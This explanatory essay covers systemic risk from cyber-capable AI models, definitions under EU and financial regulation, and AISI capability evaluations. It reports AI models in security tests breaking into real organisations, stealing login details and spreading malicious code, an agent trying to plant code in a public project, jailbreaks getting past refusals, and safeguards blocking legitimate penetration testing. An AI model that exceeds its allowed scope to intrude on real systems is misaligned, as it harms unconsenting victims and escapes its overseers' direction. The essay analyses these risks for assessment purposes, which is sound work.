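# How cyber-capable AI models create systemic risk, and how to assess it

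## What cyber-capable models do

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose AI model that can do tasks useful for breaking into computer systems, and usually for defending them too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the right tools and access, such models can find flaws in software, turn those flaws into working attacks and move through a company's network with little human help.

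Systemic risk from cyber-capable models is the risk of harm that reaches far beyond one attacker and one victim, either because a capability has spread widely or because systems depend on one another. A thief who uses one of these models to rob a single company has committed an ordinary crime with a new tool. Estimating systemic risk requires some vocabulary from computer security.

### Flaws, fixes and intrusions

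Tarn Logistics is an invented haulage company with 200 employees. It delivers food to supermarkets, which book their deliveries through a web portal. Tarn and about a thousand other hauliers bought the portal software from the same supplier. Tarn's one IT manager looks after the portal, payroll, route planning and backups.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a programming mistake in Tarn's portal might let a stranger read customers' files without logging in. A test account that the IT manager left open with an easy password would also be a vulnerability, even if the code had no mistakes. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, gives the example of Log4j, a component used in many other programs, where a flaw put millions of systems at risk overnight in 2021. According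 to the paper, finding vulnerabilities was slow, manual and expensive for years.

An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee that it can be turned into a working exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. They think it would be hard to turn that flaw into a working attack.

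When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability the maker doesn't know about, so there is no patch for even a careful customer to install. The oldest zero-day that Carlini and colleagues reported had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

The *patch gap* is the time between a patch's release and a customer installing it. Tarn's manager updates the portal on the first Sunday of each month, because the supermarkets need it on the other days. If the supplier publishes a patch the day after an update, Tarn stays exposed for about a month. During that time, attackers can study the public announcement and the patch to work out what the flaw is. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Mythos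 had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. An attacker still needs more than an exploit to break in, but a monthly update schedule can leave far more than 31 minutes to write one.

Breaking into a company takes a sequence of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. At Tarn, attackers might start by looking for systems they can reach from the internet (*reconnaissance*). They would get into one of them through the portal flaw or with a stolen password (*initial access*). They would then map the internal network (*discovery*), obtain an administrator's rights (*privilege escalation*) and move from the portal to the payroll and backup servers (*lateral movement*). Finally, they would do the damage (*impact*). They might copy the customer files, or they might carry out a ransomware attack, in which they encrypt everything,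 leaving the lorries stuck in the yard, and demand money for the key. Assessors often use a finer division from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into fourteen tactics.

Many intrusions need no zero-day. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went beyond the tests and broke into real systems. They mostly used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed login details.

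### What an agent adds

On its own, a language model produces text that a person has to act on. An *agent* is a model that a program connects to tools, such as a command line or a code editor. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. This repeats until the model reaches its goal or uses up its allotted resources.

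Carlini and colleagues used a simple version of this loop to look for zero-days. They put software and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, picks out a possible flaw, runs the software to check, and tries again if the check fails. It finishes by producing a bug report with a demonstration or by reporting that it found nothing. The researchers ran many copies at once on different files and used another copy to filter out false or trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total for all the runs is a fairer measure of the cost.

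Agents change how much expertise and labour an attacker needs for an intrusion. A model's *uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with it than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, finds that its members' safety policies mostly focus on two things. The first is help that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The second is full automation, in which the model runs the whole attack by itself. Automated attacks can run continuously against many targets at once, while human attackers have to sleep and can attend to only so many victims.

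Criminals already use software like this. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports an assessment by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre that attack software built around AI agents works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively, learns at once from failure and costs little to run. A forgotten test account like Tarn's might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. The agents are also noisy, so a company that watches its network can detect them easily, at least until someone builds quieter ones. Tarn has only one IT manager, so nobody watches its network at night.

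### Dual use

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack computers. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. An ability that helps both defenders and attackers is called *dual use*.

To fix Tarn's portal, a programmer has to find the faulty line, work out which input triggers the failure and reproduce the failure. A good programmer then keeps that input as a test to check that the fix holds. The same test is a good part of an attack on a portal that still lacks the patch.

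A model can be better at one skill than the other for a while, though. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its earlier model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one experiment on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 in the same experiment. A developer whose model is good at fixing vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them should probably not count on the difference lasting. There is also no obvious way to remove one skill and leave the other intact, so the risk depends heavily on who can use a model and on what terms.

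### Closed, restricted-access and open-weight models

A *closed model* runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can apply *safeguards*, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and can block an answer), sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and looks for abuse after the fact. Anthropic uses similar safeguards for Claude Fable, the version of its strongest model that it sells to everyone. If a cybersecurity request triggers a classifier, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic also keeps the traffic for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread across many innocent-looking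 requests.

These measures can be bypassed. In OpenAI's own tests with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. Refusals are only one layer of protection, but at that rate a patient attacker could still get some requests past the model. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale. Safeguards also block legitimate work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists penetration testing among the tasks that Fable blocks. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether its defenses hold, and Tarn's manager ought to be doing it.

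A *restricted-access model* is one that the developer hosts but offers only to users it has vetted, usually with fewer safeguards. The clearest case is in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where the same underlying model is available to everybody as Fable and to approved organisations as Mythos. The developer does most of its screening when it approves a customer, rather than on each request. It can still keep records and close an account, but it relies on having judged the customer correctly and on the customer keeping its login details secure. The risk is lower when users can reach the model only through a security product that runs it in the background and returns a set output, such as a suggested patch, because they cannot ask for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes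 products of this kind.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, run and change. Its maker cannot withdraw or monitor it. The maker can train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can train the refusals away, and they have no reason to install a classifier that would block their requests. The maker can therefore limit misuse mainly before release, when it decides what to train the model on, how to test it and whether to publish it. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell on access to hosted models, so keeping a model closed does not fully control who can use it.

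### The position in December 2026

The strongest models can now take over a defended company network in a test without human help. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had done so in every completed run. The safeguards were off and no human defenders were on duty, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which gives a median cost of $168 a run for the newer model. In September, Astra had become the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the testing firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved none of the challenges in the hardest class. Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that software makers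 were fixing vulnerabilities in surging numbers, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Both statements can be true, since some attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

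### From capability to risk

The NCSC expects AI to leave the goals of hostile actors much as they are and to raise the speed, scale and efficiency with which they work, as it says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). To get from there to an amount of harm, an assessor has to break the problem down. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this with four factors. For a given type of attack, in its simplest form:

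expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The *number of attackers* depends on skill as well as motive, so Murray and colleagues rate operations on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority work of the most capable institutions). *Attempts per attacker* rise when an agent does work that a person used to do by hand. The *chance of success* depends on the whole chain of steps, so modest gains at each step can produce a large gain overall. If an intrusion has six steps and each works 80% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the attack succeeds about 26% of the time. At 95% a step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. *Damage per success* can grow too, because a better-equipped attacker can go after larger and better-defended victims than Tarn.

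Expected harm is the product of the four factors, so a model that doubled all of them would raise it sixteenfold. The factors may not all rise together, since many new, unskilled attackers could lower the average chance of success. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios and found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, with none playing the key role. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

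The formula gives an average, which can be the same for two very different situations. Take the thousand hauliers that use the same portal as Tarn. If each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year, independently of the others, about ten will suffer one in a typical year, and the supermarkets will find other lorries. Suppose instead that every year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in the shared portal and shut down all thousand companies at once. The average is still ten a year, but in most years there are no shutdowns, and in a rare year a large part of the country's food deliveries stop. The average doesn't show whether failures happen together, which largely determines whether a risk is systemic.

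The effects also depend on who holds the capability. While a model with Astra's skills stays on OpenAI's computers, the company can tighten the safeguards or cut off access if it has made a mistake. Once an open-weight model has the same skills, anyone with suitable hardware can use it, and nobody can withdraw it. Each new user might gain only a little, but small gains across many novices could together upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum considers how to treat this cumulative uplift an open question.

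## Telling systemic risk from a single unlawful use

Whether a small gain for each of many users counts as a systemic risk depends on the definition the assessor uses. European lawyers, financial regulators and AI governance researchers define the term differently, so the same event can meet one definition but not another.

### The definition in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...", has "a significant impact on the Union market" and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, their basic rights, public security or society at large. The value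 chain runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to their customers.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" let an assessor count harm that has not happened yet. If a model could help attackers shut down all thousand hauliers that share Tarn's portal, the risk exists before anybody tries. The term "high-impact capabilities" covers only capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A robbery at Tarn with help from a mediocre model therefore falls outside the definition, both because it harms only one company and because it does not require the capabilities of the most advanced models.

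The Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for single events. The term covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harms that include a death, serious harm to property, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An AI system that kills one hospital patient has caused a serious incident even if nothing similar could happen anywhere else, but a systemic risk can exist for years without an incident.

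Independent experts appointed by the European Commission also wrote a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four systemic risks that developers who sign it agree to consider. One is "cyber offence", defined as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can add to this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by increasing the impact of attacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.

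It is a little unclear whether a large number of simple attacks would count, because the wording refers to attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated. The mention of lower barriers to entry suggests that they would. For doubtful cases, the chapter directs readers to the probability and severity of the harm and to the definition in Article 3. It also lists features that are not essential but strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. These include harm that happens too fast for anyone to respond, harm that sets off chain reactions, and disproportionate harm caused by a small number of people.

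### The financial regulators' definition

Long before AI developers took up the word "systemic", bank supervisors used it for trouble at one institution that spreads to others, as when a failing bank cannot repay the banks that lent to it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to global markets, now applies this idea to AI. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers on 28 August 2026. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports his warning that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to "undermine market confidence system-wide", particularly because so many firms rely on a few outside suppliers. The Board told firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once.

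This definition does not depend on how advanced the attacker's model was, or on whether a model was involved at all. A botched software update at a shared supplier would qualify if it stopped enough banks from working. An assessor who uses this definition studies the connections between firms, meaning who supplies whom and who would lose confidence in whom. This approach works very well for a failure of the hauliers' shared portal but badly for a thousand unrelated break-ins, because each loss might not spread beyond the firm that suffered it.

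### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the causes of harm rather than its spread. Most writers at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. The paper adds *structural* risk, which arises when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that harm becomes more likely, even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed.

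They illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the timetables could add to the risk of war without anyone misusing the railways. In computer security, the equivalent worry is that AI will strengthen attack more than defence. A government with purely defensive aims would then feel more pressure to break into its rivals' networks before they broke into its own.

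Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that people who think only about misuse and accidents look at "the last step in a causal chain". They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. An assessor can apply this by asking whether the level of risk would have changed much if one person involved had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural.

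The idea's weakness is that it has no threshold. Almost any crime has some structural cause, such as poverty or cheap locks, so an assessor who finds one still has to work out how much harm that cause adds.

### What a prosecutor asks and what an assessor asks

Criminal law is about who did what to whom. After thieves emptied accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The statement names an offender, an act and a victim. A prosecutor would also want to prove intent, but wouldn't need to know whether similar thefts were becoming more common.

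Someone assessing systemic risk asks what changes for everyone once a capability exists. They estimate how the numbers of attackers, attempts and successes, and the amount of damage, would differ with and without the model. Some of the people who bear the cost will never be attacked. If insurers raise their prices for every haulier, Tarn pays more even in a year when nobody attacks its computers.

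The same facts can be strong evidence for a prosecutor and nearly useless to a risk assessor. Suppose police catch a thief who used a model to rob Tarn, and they recover every prompt. The prosecutor now has an excellent case, but the assessor has learned only that such a robbery is possible, not whether the thief would have succeeded without the model or how many others could now do the same. Conversely, tests might show that a new model lets thousands of novices break into small companies, which would worry an assessor a great deal even if nobody had yet used it to commit a crime.

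### A very large theft at one firm

The Binance theft, at about $6.3 billion, was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, but Binance absorbed most of the damage. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the exchange shut down for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports that its rivals Tether, Circle and Coinbase froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen money, which left Binance to find roughly $3.8 billion, and that customers took no losses. Binance's founder said that the price of Bitcoin had not fallen significantly, though a founder has an interest in saying so.

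AI played a minor part. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools in getting to two more engineers' computers. Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." The laundering was fast, with a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the analysts Greig cites think it was ordinary automation under human supervision. Roberts suspects from the speed of the attack that the thieves used AI to improve their methods, but accepts that there is no evidence that AI agents carried it out.

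The theft does not meet the EU definition, because the risk was not specific to the most advanced models. It came closer to meeting the financial regulators' definition. The same crime with the same tools could have become a systemic event if Binance had held smaller reserves, or if frightened customers had also withdrawn their money from other exchanges.

Cryptocurrency hacking looks like misuse on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of this year's losses from it to North Korea, according to Greig, so a change in that one government's behaviour would remove most of the harm. That could stop being true, because Roberts expects the North Koreans and others to turn the same techniques on banks and large companies. The more groups that can do so, the less stopping any one of them would help.

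### Many small attacks

In July 2026 attackers hit more than 100 water facilities across the United States, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Most such facilities serve a small area, so disrupting one achieves little, and human hackers would need a long time to attack many one by one. This used to protect the facilities, because no single one was worth the effort, according to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. AI weakens that protection because it can automate much of the work and attack many facilities in parallel. In August the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against the kinds of equipment that water plants rely on. It is unclear how much of July's wave depended on AI.

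This is hard to see case by case. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking a haulier such as Tarn brings in £3,000 on average, allowing for those that refuse to pay, and takes £5,000 worth of a skilled person's time. Each attack would lose money, so a sensible criminal wouldn't target hauliers. If an agent cuts the cost to £500, each attack makes a profit of £2,500, and attacking all thousand companies makes £2.5 million. Yet each haulier would report a small ransomware attack much like those of ten years ago, and the police could solve any one of them without discovering that the cost of attacking had fallen.

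Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea fits this case best, because if the police arrest one gang, another can still profit from the same crime. The financial regulators' definition fits only if the losses spread, for example because the supermarkets run out of lorries. Under EU law, whether the case counts as systemic risk depends on which models the attackers use.

### Intrusions with no criminal user

In 2026, several organisations suffered break-ins that no criminal had ordered. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems in July and reported it to law enforcement. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of models it had been testing. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face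 systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company, and a user's account on another service.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into a total of three real organisations. At one company, the models took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that the model had not been targeting, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, a model broke into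 an organisation's internet-facing application.

None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. The earliest incidents happened in April and Anthropic sent its warnings on 27 July, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing.

A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone committed a hacking offence here, because such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and the people running the tests believed that the targets were imaginary. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, reports one security expert's view that companies should still face criminal charges when their AI hacks somebody, and the Center for AI Safety notes that Alabama's attorney general has demanded documents from OpenAI. Even a successful prosecution would punish a developer for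 how it ran a test, and would not identify anyone who had wanted to steal the data.

These incidents were accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but they may have a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that it had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals. The similarities between the AI incidents may also point to a shared cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents within months of each other, and an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to add malicious code to a public software project before a student caught it. All three organisations need to test strong models on attack tasks,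 and Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. Three organisations are too few to prove a common cause, but an assessor should probably ask about testing practices across the industry, not just one faulty set-up.

These incidents fit awkwardly under "cyber offence" in the EU's Code of Practice, because the model had not lowered barriers for a malicious person. They fit better under "loss of control", another of the Code's four listed risks, which covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Even that fit is partial, because Anthropic could still shut its models down, and it stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. But for a while it was directing the models without knowing where they were. An assessor who looks only for criminals made more capable by a model would miss such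 incidents.

The actual harm was far smaller than in the Binance theft, and the rate was low, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But nobody chose the victims, so almost any organisation on the internet could have been one, even one with nothing worth stealing.

### Is "systemic" just a word for crime in bulk?

A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still find the word "systemic" unhelpful. A thousand break-ins are separate crimes, each with an offender and a victim. The law already covers them, and their losses can simply be added up. On this view, calling the risk "systemic" makes the total sound more mysterious than it is and shifts blame from the criminals to the companies that make the tools. The sceptic can also point to the NCSC's statement that none of the weaknesses in this autumn's AI-assisted attacks were new.

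I think this objection is right about some cases, and an assessor should concede them. If each victim would suffer the same harm whether or not others were attacked, the total harm is just the sum of their losses, and "more crime" is a fair description. The objection fails when victims depend on the same limited help.

Evidence of this appeared in the autumn of 2026. Companies that suffer a serious break-in often hire incident responders to remove the attackers and restore the systems. BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported on 30 November that incident response firms were turning victims away. According to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), one of them, Sygnia, reached full capacity on 29 October after simultaneous calls from an Asian client, an American company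 hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses. The surge had even overloaded some ransomware gangs, so labour shortages can slow criminals too.

Suppose that a region's responders can help ten companies a week, and that each company resumes work at the end of the week in which it gets help. If attackers hit ten companies at once, the companies lose ten weeks of work in total. If attackers hit twenty, ten companies lose one week each and the other ten lose two, so doubling the attacks triples the total loss to thirty weeks. Ten of those weeks were lost because companies had to wait while responders helped others, and no court would find that delay in any single attacker's conduct.

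A shortage like this may not last, since responders can hire people and use AI themselves. But a second reason to treat the total separately is that the remedies differ. Police can deal with an offender but can't do much about a fall in the price of attacks, whereas developers can restrict access to a model and software makers can fix flaws for everyone at once. Looking at the total doesn't excuse the criminals, who are still guilty even if poor security made their attacks easier.

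### Models behind the frontier

The EU definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, which makes it awkward for estimating total harm, because attackers often use other models. The Center for AI Safety describes a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that state-sponsored Chinese hackers were launching more than twice as many attacks with AI as before. According to the Taiwanese researchers behind the finding, the hackers mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It was less capable than its competitors but cheaper to run and less likely to refuse. If a weaker model can double the number of attacks, it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the strongest ones.

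The frontier also moves, so a model that is among the most advanced in January may be well behind by December. The wording of Article 3 would then weigh against treating it as a systemic risk, even though it can still do everything it could do in January and more criminals have learned how to use it.

In practice the law is less strict than this suggests. The European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Because this threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances, it covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter regard this as a fault. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. CERRE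 (2025), a Brussels think tank, noted doubts about whether training computation is "a sufficient, or even necessary" way to estimate a model's risk. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The word "impact" might allow the Commission to designate a weaker model that is very widely used.

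There are decent reasons for a narrow definition, since new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models and a regulator with a small staff can check a dozen developers far more thoroughly than several hundred. But the definition only identifies which companies owe special duties and doesn't estimate how much harm to expect.

Suppose that hauliers would suffer 1,000 attacks a year without AI, that older models have raised the number to 1,800, and that a new frontier model raises it to 2,000. The new model's developer can truthfully report that the model adds 200 attacks, or about 11%. But AI as a whole has doubled the total, and 800 of the 1,000 extra attacks come from older models, which the definition may not cover. An assessor should report both the new model's increase and the total increase from AI, because the 200 attacks matter to the decision to release the new model, and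 the other 800 will continue whatever its developer decides.

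## Testing what a model can do alone

To estimate how many attacks a new model adds, an assessor first needs to know what the model can do without human help. The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years. AISI mainly uses two kinds of test. In short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network, it must carry out a whole attack.

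### Short tasks

Many of the short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Testers build a small system with a weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model, running as an agent, has to find the weakness, exploit it and submit the flag. A program checks the answer, so marking is quick and largely objective. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

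AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses four levels, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task suits someone with less than a year's experience, while an expert-level task typically calls for more than ten years. AISI normally runs each model ten times on each task and averages the results. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. By late 2025 they completed them 50% of the time, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

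Models soon began to score well at the top level. Digital Today reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one reverse engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

Passing such tasks doesn't prove that a model could break into a company like Tarn. To do that, it would have to find the weak system among many, get from the portal to the payroll server and recover from its own mistakes.

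### From success rates to a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute calculates it. AISI first assigns each short task a length, based on timing human experts for more than a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and looks at how the success rate changes with length.

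AISI took the method from METR, a research non-profit, which fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^s)

L is the length of the task, and H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. s determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model with H = 2 hours and s = 1 succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of six-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is the task length at which the formula gives 0.8, which is 30 minutes. At 95%, its horizon is only about 6 minutes. Because the same model has a different horizon at each success rate, a time horizon quoted without a success rate means very little.

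AISI now reports time horizons at an 80% success rate. In its worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. A high success rate makes sense for judging whether a model is reliable, but an attacker may not need reliability. If an attacker can try five times at no extra risk, and the attempts are independent, a model that completes a task half the time will succeed at least once in about 97% of cases. The 80% horizon therefore understates what such an attacker could do with the model.

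Choosing a success rate of 80% instead of 50% has less effect on the rate of growth. If s is the same for every model, the change shrinks every model's horizon by the same proportion, so the doubling time stays the same. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both success rates.

The other important setting is a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with slightly more tokens. AISI accepts that this understates what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare old and new models fairly, and because the newest models succeed too often without one for a horizon to be calculated. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the limit probably also understates how much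 models have improved.

In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Some of the difference may come from the choice of period. The 4.7-month estimate covers the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the trend in the December report goes back to early 2023. But the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on software engineering give a similar figure of 4.2 months.

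Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not say by how much. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Testers need to see where a model starts to fail before they can fit the curve, and these two hardly failed. The test is *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described saturation as a general problem for tests of hacking skill.

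### Whole attacks on a cyber range

AISI began building ranges well before its short tasks became too easy. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, but found them unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. This requires exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the attack is scored in 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, so testers can see how far a failed run got. The model works through a standard agent program on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes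 with security tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short tasks.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had finished it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

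With only ten attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score 3 or lower in about 27% of such tests and 6 or higher in about 26%. However, the result on Cooling Tower suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

Both ranges were also easy targets by real-world standards. Nobody was defending the networks, and AISI had deliberately left a weak route through The Last Ones. In May, AISI said it could not tell from this evidence how models would do against real systems that are defended.

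### Zero Energy

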